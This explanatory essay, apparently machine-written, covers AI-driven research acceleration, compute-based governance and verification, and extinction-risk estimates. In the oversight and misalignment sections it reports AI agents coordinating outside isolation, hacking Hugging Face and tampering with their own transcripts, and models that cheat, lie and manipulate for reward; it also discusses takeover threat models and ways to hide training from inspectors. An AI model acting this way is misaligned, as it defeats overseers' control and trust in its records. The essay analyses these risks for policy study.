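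Anthropic certainly had the means to buy more compute. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's total, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the company's revenue growth at about tenfold a year. But Tadepalli infers the increase in experimental compute from what a sensible company would do, without measuring it directly. He also assumes that each additional unit costs the same, though Anthropic may have had to take chips from customers or training. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his argument, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of another unit rose about 2.5-fold each time compute doubled. The same summary quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that ideas and compute now limit the work, and code no longer does.

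Tadepalli's division also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added experimental compute because AI had made the extra compute useful, then neither part of the speed-up would have happened without AI, and METR's 80% is a reasonable answer. The smaller share is the better estimate of what a company could do with a fixed stock of chips, because that company would not have the extra compute.

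The confounder also matters for the dispute about ceilings. If software used to supply half of Anthropic's progress and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software must now improve 2.8 times as fast as before to produce a 1.9-fold overall pace. Under the pessimistic version of the research formula, with ρ at −0.4 and two-thirds of the weight on compute, even unlimited labour could not speed software up by more than that. Anthropic's labour is far from unlimited, so METR's central estimate is evidence against a ceiling that low, unless experimental compute also grew unusually fast or the index exaggerates the gains.

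METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the details. The finding would also hold if Anthropic expected to keep buying all the experimental compute it needed, so it is little evidence of what would happen if the supply stopped growing. A doubled pace also doesn't show that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each point on the capabilities index to raise research effort by about 15%.

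### Holding compute fixed

METR's trial of six AI models on the GPT-2 speed record comes closer to a controlled test, because a record counts only if it is set on specified chips. METR compared how much AI agents and human contributors spent to cut the training time by each additional percentage point. The agents' early gains were cheap but soon levelled off, so more labour of the same quality did not produce the ideas needed for further progress. At Anthropic, AI mostly works as an assistant, so a person can supply the next idea when the AI runs out of them.

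Anthropic has a similar test for its own models, in which Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small language model. The score comes from timing the code, so nobody has to rate the work. But like the speedrun, the test measures one kind of engineering, where results are quick and clear. A model could become excellent at it without being able to choose a good research direction.

Distinguishing the effect of AI labour on progress from that of compute would require companies to publish separate monthly figures for the compute they use for final training runs, for experiments and for running AI researchers. They would also need to publish the number of human research staff and the scores of their best internal models, dated by when training finished. They could publish each compute series as an index starting at 100, since only growth matters, and this would reveal less to competitors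 than the raw amounts. Measuring algorithmic efficiency at a fixed training size would help show whether new methods work without larger runs.

These series would still leave some doubt, because a company gives more compute to the projects it expects to succeed. Anthropic could remove much of that doubt by giving some randomly chosen teams the newest models while keeping their experimental compute at its old growth rate. If those teams sped up almost as much as the others, AI labour would account for most of the speed-up. METR might be able to report on such a test in more detail than it could in November. Since October, six of its employees have had access to Anthropic's systems much like that of the company's own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their risk assessments without prior approval, though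 Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

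## Whether governments could control AI by controlling compute

METR could study Anthropic's research because Anthropic allowed it to. Governments that wanted to limit AI would also have to deal with companies and rival states that refuse to cooperate. Anyone can copy or hide an algorithm, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. If dangerous AI needs many chips, governments could try to limit it by controlling them.

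Very few firms can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that three firms make the fast memory the chips need. Governments that monitored these firms could follow each new chip to its buyer. Large groups of chips are also easy to spot. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and the building that houses them needs an unusual amount of cooling equipment for its size.

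### How a training limit would work

Governments could ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI draft a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing models.

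This limit is strict enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. The proposed limits span a factor of a thousand, partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could check that their rivals were obeying such a limit. Each country would first declare where its AI chips are. Inspectors would count them, check the identity of a random sample and install cameras so that nobody could move chips unnoticed. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because fewer than 20 plants make them.

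Inspectors could ignore hardware that is too weak for a large training run. For the remaining hardware, each data centre would record what its chips did. Inspectors would repeat some of the recorded work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. The owner wouldn't have to explain every hour of chip time, as long as the unexplained hours were too few for a banned training run.

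The share of chip-hours that inspectors would have to account for depends on the limit on training compute. Suppose a data centre has 5,000 H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but averaging 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take these chips about six days, or 1.6% of their time in a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the chip-hours to rule it out. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the whole data centre could not reach it in a year, and inspectors would only have to check that it was not being used with other data centres for the same run.

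Data centres can work together on one run, so Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside the group and a slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers to users, but not the constant updates that training across many groups requires. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit would hinder some permitted uses, such as generating video, and it would fail if developers learned to train with much less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that progress in this kind of training could make large runs physically undetectable within a decade.

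Cheaper checks are easier to fool. Training might use 40% of a chip's capacity and answering users 20%, so inspectors could try to tell them apart by power consumption. But a government could disguise training by running it at half speed, and taking twice as long may be acceptable for a secret project. Most of the better methods still need years of development. Scher and Thiergart think governments could make up for the missing technology in the meantime by giving inspectors more access.

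### Chips that nobody declares

Inspectors can check only the chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. A program for finding data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

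Running at 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s could already complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. A site that size is slightly too small for satellites to find reliably, so governments would have to rely on tracking chips. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and can trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips, although intelligence agencies may find more than public researchers can.

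### How better algorithms weaken the limit

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), also of MIRI, describes two effects of better algorithms. A model trained legally just below the compute limit becomes more capable every year, so governments have to keep lowering the limit. Eventually, people can also train a dangerous model on hardware too small to monitor. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

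One H100 running all year at 40% of full speed performs about 1.3×10²² FLOP. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the requirement would have to fall by a factor of about 8,000 before that one chip could train it in a year. The table shows how many years this would take at three rates from earlier studies: 3× a year for pre-training, 6× for the most capable models and 60× for the highest catch-up estimate. It also shows when the requirement would fall to the largest run the MIRI treaty permits, and to what 16 unmonitored H100s could do in a year.

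| Dangerous training fits within | Compute (FLOP) | Fall needed | Years at 3× | Years at 6× | Years at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest permitted run | 10²⁴ | 100× | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 16 H100s for a year | 2×10²³ | 500× | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| One H100 for a year | 1.3×10²² | 8,000× | 8.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

Governments can respond to the first row by lowering the limit. The second row is more serious, because they would have to find and monitor groups of fewer than 16 chips. Better hardware would shorten all these times. Scher and Thiergart use a figure of 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar each year. At that rate, if algorithms improve 3× a year, the price of one H100 would be enough after about six and a half years instead of eight.

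The 60× rate is probably too high to apply to a compute limit that prevents anyone from building a dangerous model, because developers would have no such model to catch up with. Catch-up rates become much more relevant if a company builds one before governments act.

Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues caution that a major invention might arrive with little warning. An invention as large as the transformer would shorten the eight years to about six. If somebody found the far more efficient kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects, the limit might fail immediately.

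Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better general-purpose AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments could interview these people and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs. Barnett thinks governments would need a restriction of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. It would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips. The NanoGPT contributors, for example, needed too little hardware for satellites to detect. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve much less once AI could do the research.

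### If the gains are smaller on small hardware

The table assumes that new methods help a single chip as much as a large data centre. The MIT experiments suggest that the most important ones helped less in small runs, which would give governments more time. Forethought calculates from the MIT results that, between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose only 155-fold for runs that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. At that rate, the 8,000-fold fall would take 14 years. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, so the fall would take longer without another discovery of that size.

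However, an H100 performs 10¹⁸ FLOP in under an hour. In a year, it can reach the MIT team's compute figure for a notable 2023 model, and many scale-dependent gains have already appeared at that size. According to one study that Forethought cites, mixture-of-experts models are about seven times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10²² FLOP. The 14-year figure is therefore a poor guide to what someone could do with one chip in a year.

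New methods may also favor small training runs more than old ones did, because a limit on compute would give developers a strong reason to look for methods that work at that scale. Some existing methods seem to help small runs more than large ones. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the training text improved small runs but became harmful with enough compute. Nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with scale.

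American export controls, which restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, are a partial test of whether governments can control AI by controlling compute. Josephson notes that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 under these controls, on weaker chips and in far fewer chip-hours than Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But the most helpful methods work best at large scale, and DeepSeek still used far more hardware than anyone could hide in a shipping container. Better algorithms let a large company get around a shortage of chips, but doing without a data centre is much harder.

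Forethought concludes that if most gains do depend on scale, a limit on training would last longer and governments would have less need to restrict research. The opposite policy, letting training runs grow while holding back algorithms, would work badly because large runs would make better methods obvious. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so researchers would almost certainly notice the improvement.

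### What happens when a pause ends

A pause in large training runs might lead to a bigger jump in AI capabilities later. Most of a company's research compute may go to experiments and similar work, as OpenAI's did in 2024, so most of its research could continue under a ban on large runs. Factories would also keep making chips. When the pause ended, developers could combine years of better algorithms with a hardware overhang (the extra chips built up during the pause).

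Suppose the pause lasts two years, while algorithmic efficiency rises 3× a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5× a year. When it ends, developers could increase the effective compute of their largest run about 56-fold in one step. If effective compute normally grows 15× a year, that is a year and a half of growth. AI would still be less advanced than it would have been without the pause, but people would have missed the intermediate models, from which they might have learned what goes wrong. If algorithm research had stopped as well, the increase would be about sixfold, or eight months of growth.

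This assumes that developers can use everything they have accumulated straight away. *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether progress after a pause would resume at its old rate or catch up with the old trend, and guesses that the answer is somewhere in between. A huge training run takes money and months of preparation, and methods that worked in small tests may fail at that scale. One argument in the replies to *AI pause will likely backfire* is that progress may catch up only gradually and partly, so a pause would still delay powerful AI.

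*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for sudden catch-up in other technologies after their development had stopped, and found it uncommon. Land speed records showed some, but it didn't last. This is weak evidence about a pause that covers only large AI training runs, because AI researchers would keep working during the pause, whereas people put little effort into a technology while its development is stopped. Governments could reduce the jump in AI capabilities after a pause by raising the limit on training runs in small steps, or by restricting chip production, as two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would do.

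The philosopher William MacAskill has a related worry about delay in general. In the discussion around *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he leans towards thinking faster progress now would be mildly good, though he often changes his mind. If AI learns to improve its own software while chips are still scarce, he expects the resulting intelligence explosion to go less far. This is a reason against a delay in which chips pile up, but a much weaker one against an agreement that also limits the number of chips.

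### When a temporary limit reduces extinction risk

A limit on compute has to start before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but a few chips can run the trained model, and the parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte. Barnett argues that a developer could not prove to other countries that it had deleted every copy. Governments would then have to monitor how people use even small groups of chips. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a more dangerous one. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, some models may already be close to meeting that definition.

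A limit that starts in time but lasts only five or ten years postpones the danger, and it lowers the total risk of extinction only if people use the time to make AI safer or to prepare for it. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want restrictions to last until safety researchers have solved problems reliably for years. That could take decades, much longer than any time in the table, so their plan depends heavily on restricting research.

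How a limit on compute ends also affects the risk of extinction. Suppose three closely watched companies build dangerous AI, and each has a 2% chance of causing extinction. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 6%. Now suppose the limit holds until a hundred groups can build the same AI on hardware nobody monitors. Even if better safety methods have cut the risk from each group to 0.5%, the total is about 39%. These numbers are invented, and safe AI built earlier might protect people from the later groups. But a delay could make each project safer and still raise the total risk if governments keep the limit until it stops working.

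Governments could avoid this by letting a few monitored projects go ahead while dangerous training still takes a large data centre. Barnett finds no clear sign that would come before the point of no return, so governments would have to decide when to act without knowing how much time was left. Barnett recommends taking steps now to keep the option open, such as building location tracking into new chips and renting computing power to small users instead of selling them chips. These measures would not slow AI down by themselves, so they would reduce extinction risk only if governments later used the control they had kept.

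## How far the question moves estimates of extinction risk

Compute controls protect people only while governments enforce them, but a natural shortage of compute would need no inspectors. If better software cannot set off an intelligence explosion on existing chips, that limit applies to every company and country, including those that would never sign a treaty. To see how much safer this would make us, we can split the risk of extinction into two parts:

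risk = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Here p is the probability of a software intelligence explosion, a is the extinction risk if one happens, and b is the extinction risk if none does.

For example, we can set p at 0.49, the share of Tadepalli's simulations in which an explosion happened. If a is 20% and b is 5%, the total risk is about 12%, and proof that an explosion was impossible would reduce it to 5%. But if a is 95% and b is 90%, the total risk is about 92%, and the same proof would only reduce it to 90%.

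When p changes, the risk changes by the change in p multiplied by the difference between a and b. In Tadepalli's simulations, p ranged from 0 to 0.85, depending on how fast efficiency improved. The table shows how much the risk changes across this range for three invented pairs of a and b.

| Risk with an explosion (a) | Risk without one (b) | Total if p = 0 | Total if p = 0.49 | Total if p = 0.85 |
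|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 12% | 18% |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 92% | 94% |
| 3% | 2% | 2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

The people in the last two rows disagree greatly about the danger, but neither has much reason to care whether an explosion is possible. Studies of algorithms help to estimate p, but they don't measure the gap between a and b, which depends on how AI systems behave and how people respond.

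The leap that Byrnes expects from a new algorithm would not require self-improving AI, so its danger belongs in b. The formula also doesn't show that evidence about compute can change a and b as well as p. For instance, if research turns out to need huge experiments, an explosion is less likely, and dangerous research will stay inside a few large companies, which may be easier to regulate.

### What an explosion would add to the danger

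In September 2026, Chan and an unusually broad group of colleagues argued that an explosion could greatly increase the risks from AI. The group includes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They calculate that if returns to research stayed at their historical level after full automation, and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. They name extinction as an extreme result of losing control of AI but don't estimate its probability.

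Their first concern is that dangers could arrive faster than defences. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly warns that AI capabilities could speed up relative to safety research, deliberation inside the AI company and society's ability to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could fit a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Besides AI takeover, the dangers they list include new weapons of mass destruction, which could kill people even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

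A fast enough intelligence explosion could also turn a country's small lead in military research into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues worry that rivals who expected this might attack first.

Their concern about oversight, by contrast, applies even if progress never accelerates. As a company hands its research to AI, its staff lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot faults, and a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from what its developers intended) could corrupt the training of its successors. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This happened without an explosion, so part of the risk of losing control belongs in b.

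There are also reasons to think the gap is small. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give people time to respond. Physical experiments and supply chains may still slow new technologies. AI could also speed up safety research, and if it did so as much as it sped up everything else, an explosion might add little danger. Expecting safety to keep pace seems too optimistic for threats like engineered viruses, where the defence depends on factories and clinics. So a is probably higher than b, but we can't tell from these arguments by how much.

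### Fast progress without an explosion

If AI progress without an explosion took fifty years, b might be very low. Compute-centred models predict faster progress. Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published one in 2023. It assumes that an AI's ability depends on the effective compute used to train it and that no new paradigm arrives. He guessed that an AI able to do all human work would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of it, weighted by economic value. His median forecast was that AI would cross this gap in about three years and become far better than people within another year.

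AI speeds up both software and hardware research in Davidson's model, so the three-year estimate includes the effect of that acceleration. But assuming that recent growth continues gives almost the same answer.

| Growth each year | Years to gain 10,000× effective compute |
|---|---|
| Training compute 5×, algorithmic efficiency 3× | 3.4 |
| Training compute 2.5×, algorithmic efficiency 3× | 4.6 |
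| Training compute 5×, algorithms unchanged | 5.7 |
| Training compute fixed, algorithmic efficiency 3× | 8.4 |
| Training compute 2.5×, algorithms unchanged | 10 |

The first row uses Epoch AI's growth rate for frontier training runs and Ho and colleagues' rate for pre-training. The second assumes that compute grows only as fast as chip sales, as might happen when companies can no longer raise their spending so quickly. Davidson's gap is the least certain number here, since he thought it could be anything from tenfold to a billionfold. At the rates in the first row, closing a hundredfold gap would take under two years, and closing a billionfold gap would take almost eight.

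Progress can therefore be limited by compute and still be fast, as long as investors keep paying for more chips. Three to six years is long enough for people to see weaker systems fail, but it is a short time to negotiate a treaty and build the inspection system that would make it work.

AI could also improve its own hardware. *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes an explosion driven by software alone, one that also relies on better chip technology, and one in which AI expands chip production as well. Even if a software-only explosion were ruled out, the other two would remain possible. They would probably be slower and easier to see, because they require building factories.

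### Taking over before building more factories

Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether a company could develop AI capable of taking over without first using AI to raise the production of computing power more than tenfold above its trend. If it couldn't, the world would have several protections. Building factories would slow the company down and give people a warning, since everyone would see that AI was transforming the economy. The company would also depend on firms such as ASML, so those firms and their governments could influence what it did next.

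Greenblatt thinks that if AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, there is about a 75% chance that a company could do without this expansion. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that it will actually happen this way.

He gives only about a 50% chance that a software explosion is feasible, by which he means one that adds more than roughly five years of software progress. Even if every feasible explosion led to AI that could take over, the other 25 percentage points would have to come from cases where an explosion is not feasible. So he must think that, in those cases, AI has at least an even chance of becoming able to take over without the expansion. This could happen if a company bought a much larger share of existing chip production. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI used only around 15% of TSMC's most advanced capacity, and factories could switch from phone chips to AI chips.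 A large algorithmic advance, or a single burst of faster research that then died out, might also be enough.

One reader objected that hardware, algorithms and spending have always risen together. Hardware production has always grown more slowly than algorithms have improved, and the reader saw no reason for that gap to widen just as AI became able to take over. Greenblatt answered with a calculation that supported a software explosion. Another reader found a mistake in it, and the corrected return to research was about 0.9, just below the 1 needed for acceleration. Greenblatt accepted the correction, but he also came to think that better algorithms increase the work AI can do by more than he had assumed, which would put the return well above 1. As in Tadepalli's model, a modest change in one assumption is enough to change the outcome.

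Another objection is to the definition of being able to take over. Greenblatt and Mallen required more than a 25% chance of success, with human allies permitted, if nobody else had powerful AI. A reader pointed out that current AI might already qualify, because any country with sole access to it would have a huge advantage. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was problematic. A stricter one in the same discussion requires that governments could no longer prevent a takeover by intervening within a few months. The 75% is less alarming on the looser definition, but a shortage of chips still gives warning only if a company has to wait for new factories.

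### Whether more time would correct misaligned goals

The speed of hardware growth does not change what training rewards. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who defended gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky in 2021, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A company that bought its chips slowly over ten years could still have the same problem.

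The usual reply is that ten years would give people more chances to solve it. The table breaks one person's estimate into steps to show how much this could matter. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. One reviewer of the book thinks there is only a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower us all. The middle column gives the reviewer's numbers, and the last column gives invented numbers for a world in which an intelligence explosion leaves people much less time.

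| Step | Reviewer's estimate | With much less time |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned | 30% | 30% |
| Researchers fail to correct this with better methods | 30% | 60% |
| Near-disasters do not lead people to shut the AI down | 40% | 80% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 80% |
| All five | 2.6% | 10% |

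The risk quadruples even though training is no more likely to go wrong. The same loss of time would raise the estimate much less for someone who thinks researchers would fail 95% of the time even with decades to work. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares could stop believing in a fast takeoff and still expect extinction. They disagree with the reviewer mostly about whether people can align AI at all.

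The reviewer's estimate of the chance of a shutdown is open to doubt. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. People did not abandon AI afterwards. But the reviewer expects a shutdown after something far worse, such as AI seizing a city, so the attack is weak evidence of how people would respond then.

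### When the danger would arrive

If dangerous AI requires a new algorithm, it could take a long time to arrive. Suppose the discovery has a 2% chance of happening each year, and the sudden jump in capabilities afterwards has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The discovery then has an 18% chance of happening within ten years, so the extinction risk over that decade is under 4%. Compute-bound AI that is certain to arrive within the decade, and has a 5% chance of killing everyone, would be more dangerous over the same period. Over fifty years, the algorithmic discovery would be more dangerous, because it has a 64% chance of happening, which raises the extinction risk from it to about 13%.

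A person can therefore think that algorithm-bound AI is more dangerous when it comes but less dangerous for anyone alive today. How much the wait helps depends on how people use it. They could strengthen institutions and defences against new diseases whatever kind of AI they expected. Safety research is harder to do in advance, because methods that work on language models may fail on an algorithm that hasn't been invented yet.

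Forecasters disagree by decades about how soon AI could become dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expects this by 2028. Both groups expect general AI, defined as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, much later. If it arrives this century, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Christiano, by contrast, sees a high risk of AI takeover within three years.

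Someone who accepts the later dates could agree with Christiano about how dangerous such AI would be and still estimate a much lower risk for the next ten years.

### What experts and individuals estimate

The most widely cited estimate from AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. It has surveyed researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at about 5%. The question combined the two outcomes, so the result does not show how much of the 5% was for extinction alone.

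*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the same question. The models learned from human writing, which includes much argument about this question, so their answer is hardly independent evidence.

Superforecasters have usually put the risk of extinction or disempowerment below 1%, though at least one group's estimate was near 28%. They have also badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. People who work on existential risk give higher figures. Fifty-nine attendees at a 2026 existential risk summit gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but people who think the danger is small seldom choose to work in the field.

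Recent forecasts of less extreme harm are much higher. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. A bad industrial accident can kill 50 people, so these forecasts are almost useless for estimating extinction risk.

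None of these headline figures gives separate estimates for worlds with and without an explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered questions about AI-driven research in an earlier wave, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and questions about major risks in a later one. Comparing the same people's answers across the two waves would show whether those who expect faster research also expect more harm, but not what they think would happen if research sped up.

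People who give high estimates do attach conditions to them, but the conditions concern policy. Christiano thinks the chance of AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects realistic precautions to lower the risk but still leave it exceptionally high, and he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. If a takeover had a 30% chance of killing everyone, a 50% chance of takeover would mean about a 15% risk of extinction.

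Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of human extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites this figure in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, along with an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Greenblatt's estimate is tied more closely to the speed of AI research. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), he gives a 35–40% chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040. He expects that full automation could compress four to five years of AI progress into one, and he worries that AI systems' habit of cheating for rewards could grow into serious misalignment.

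We cannot tell from one of these totals alone how much a shortage of compute should lower it. If we treat the researchers' 5% as a risk of extinction and keep p at 0.49, ruling out an explosion would remove the entire risk if a were 10% and b were 0, but would change nothing if a and b were both 5%. Even a total of 50% is compatible with b being as low as 2%, if an explosion would certainly kill everyone. A survey that asked each person for p, a and b separately would show how large they think the gap between a and b is, although their values for a and b would still be guesses.
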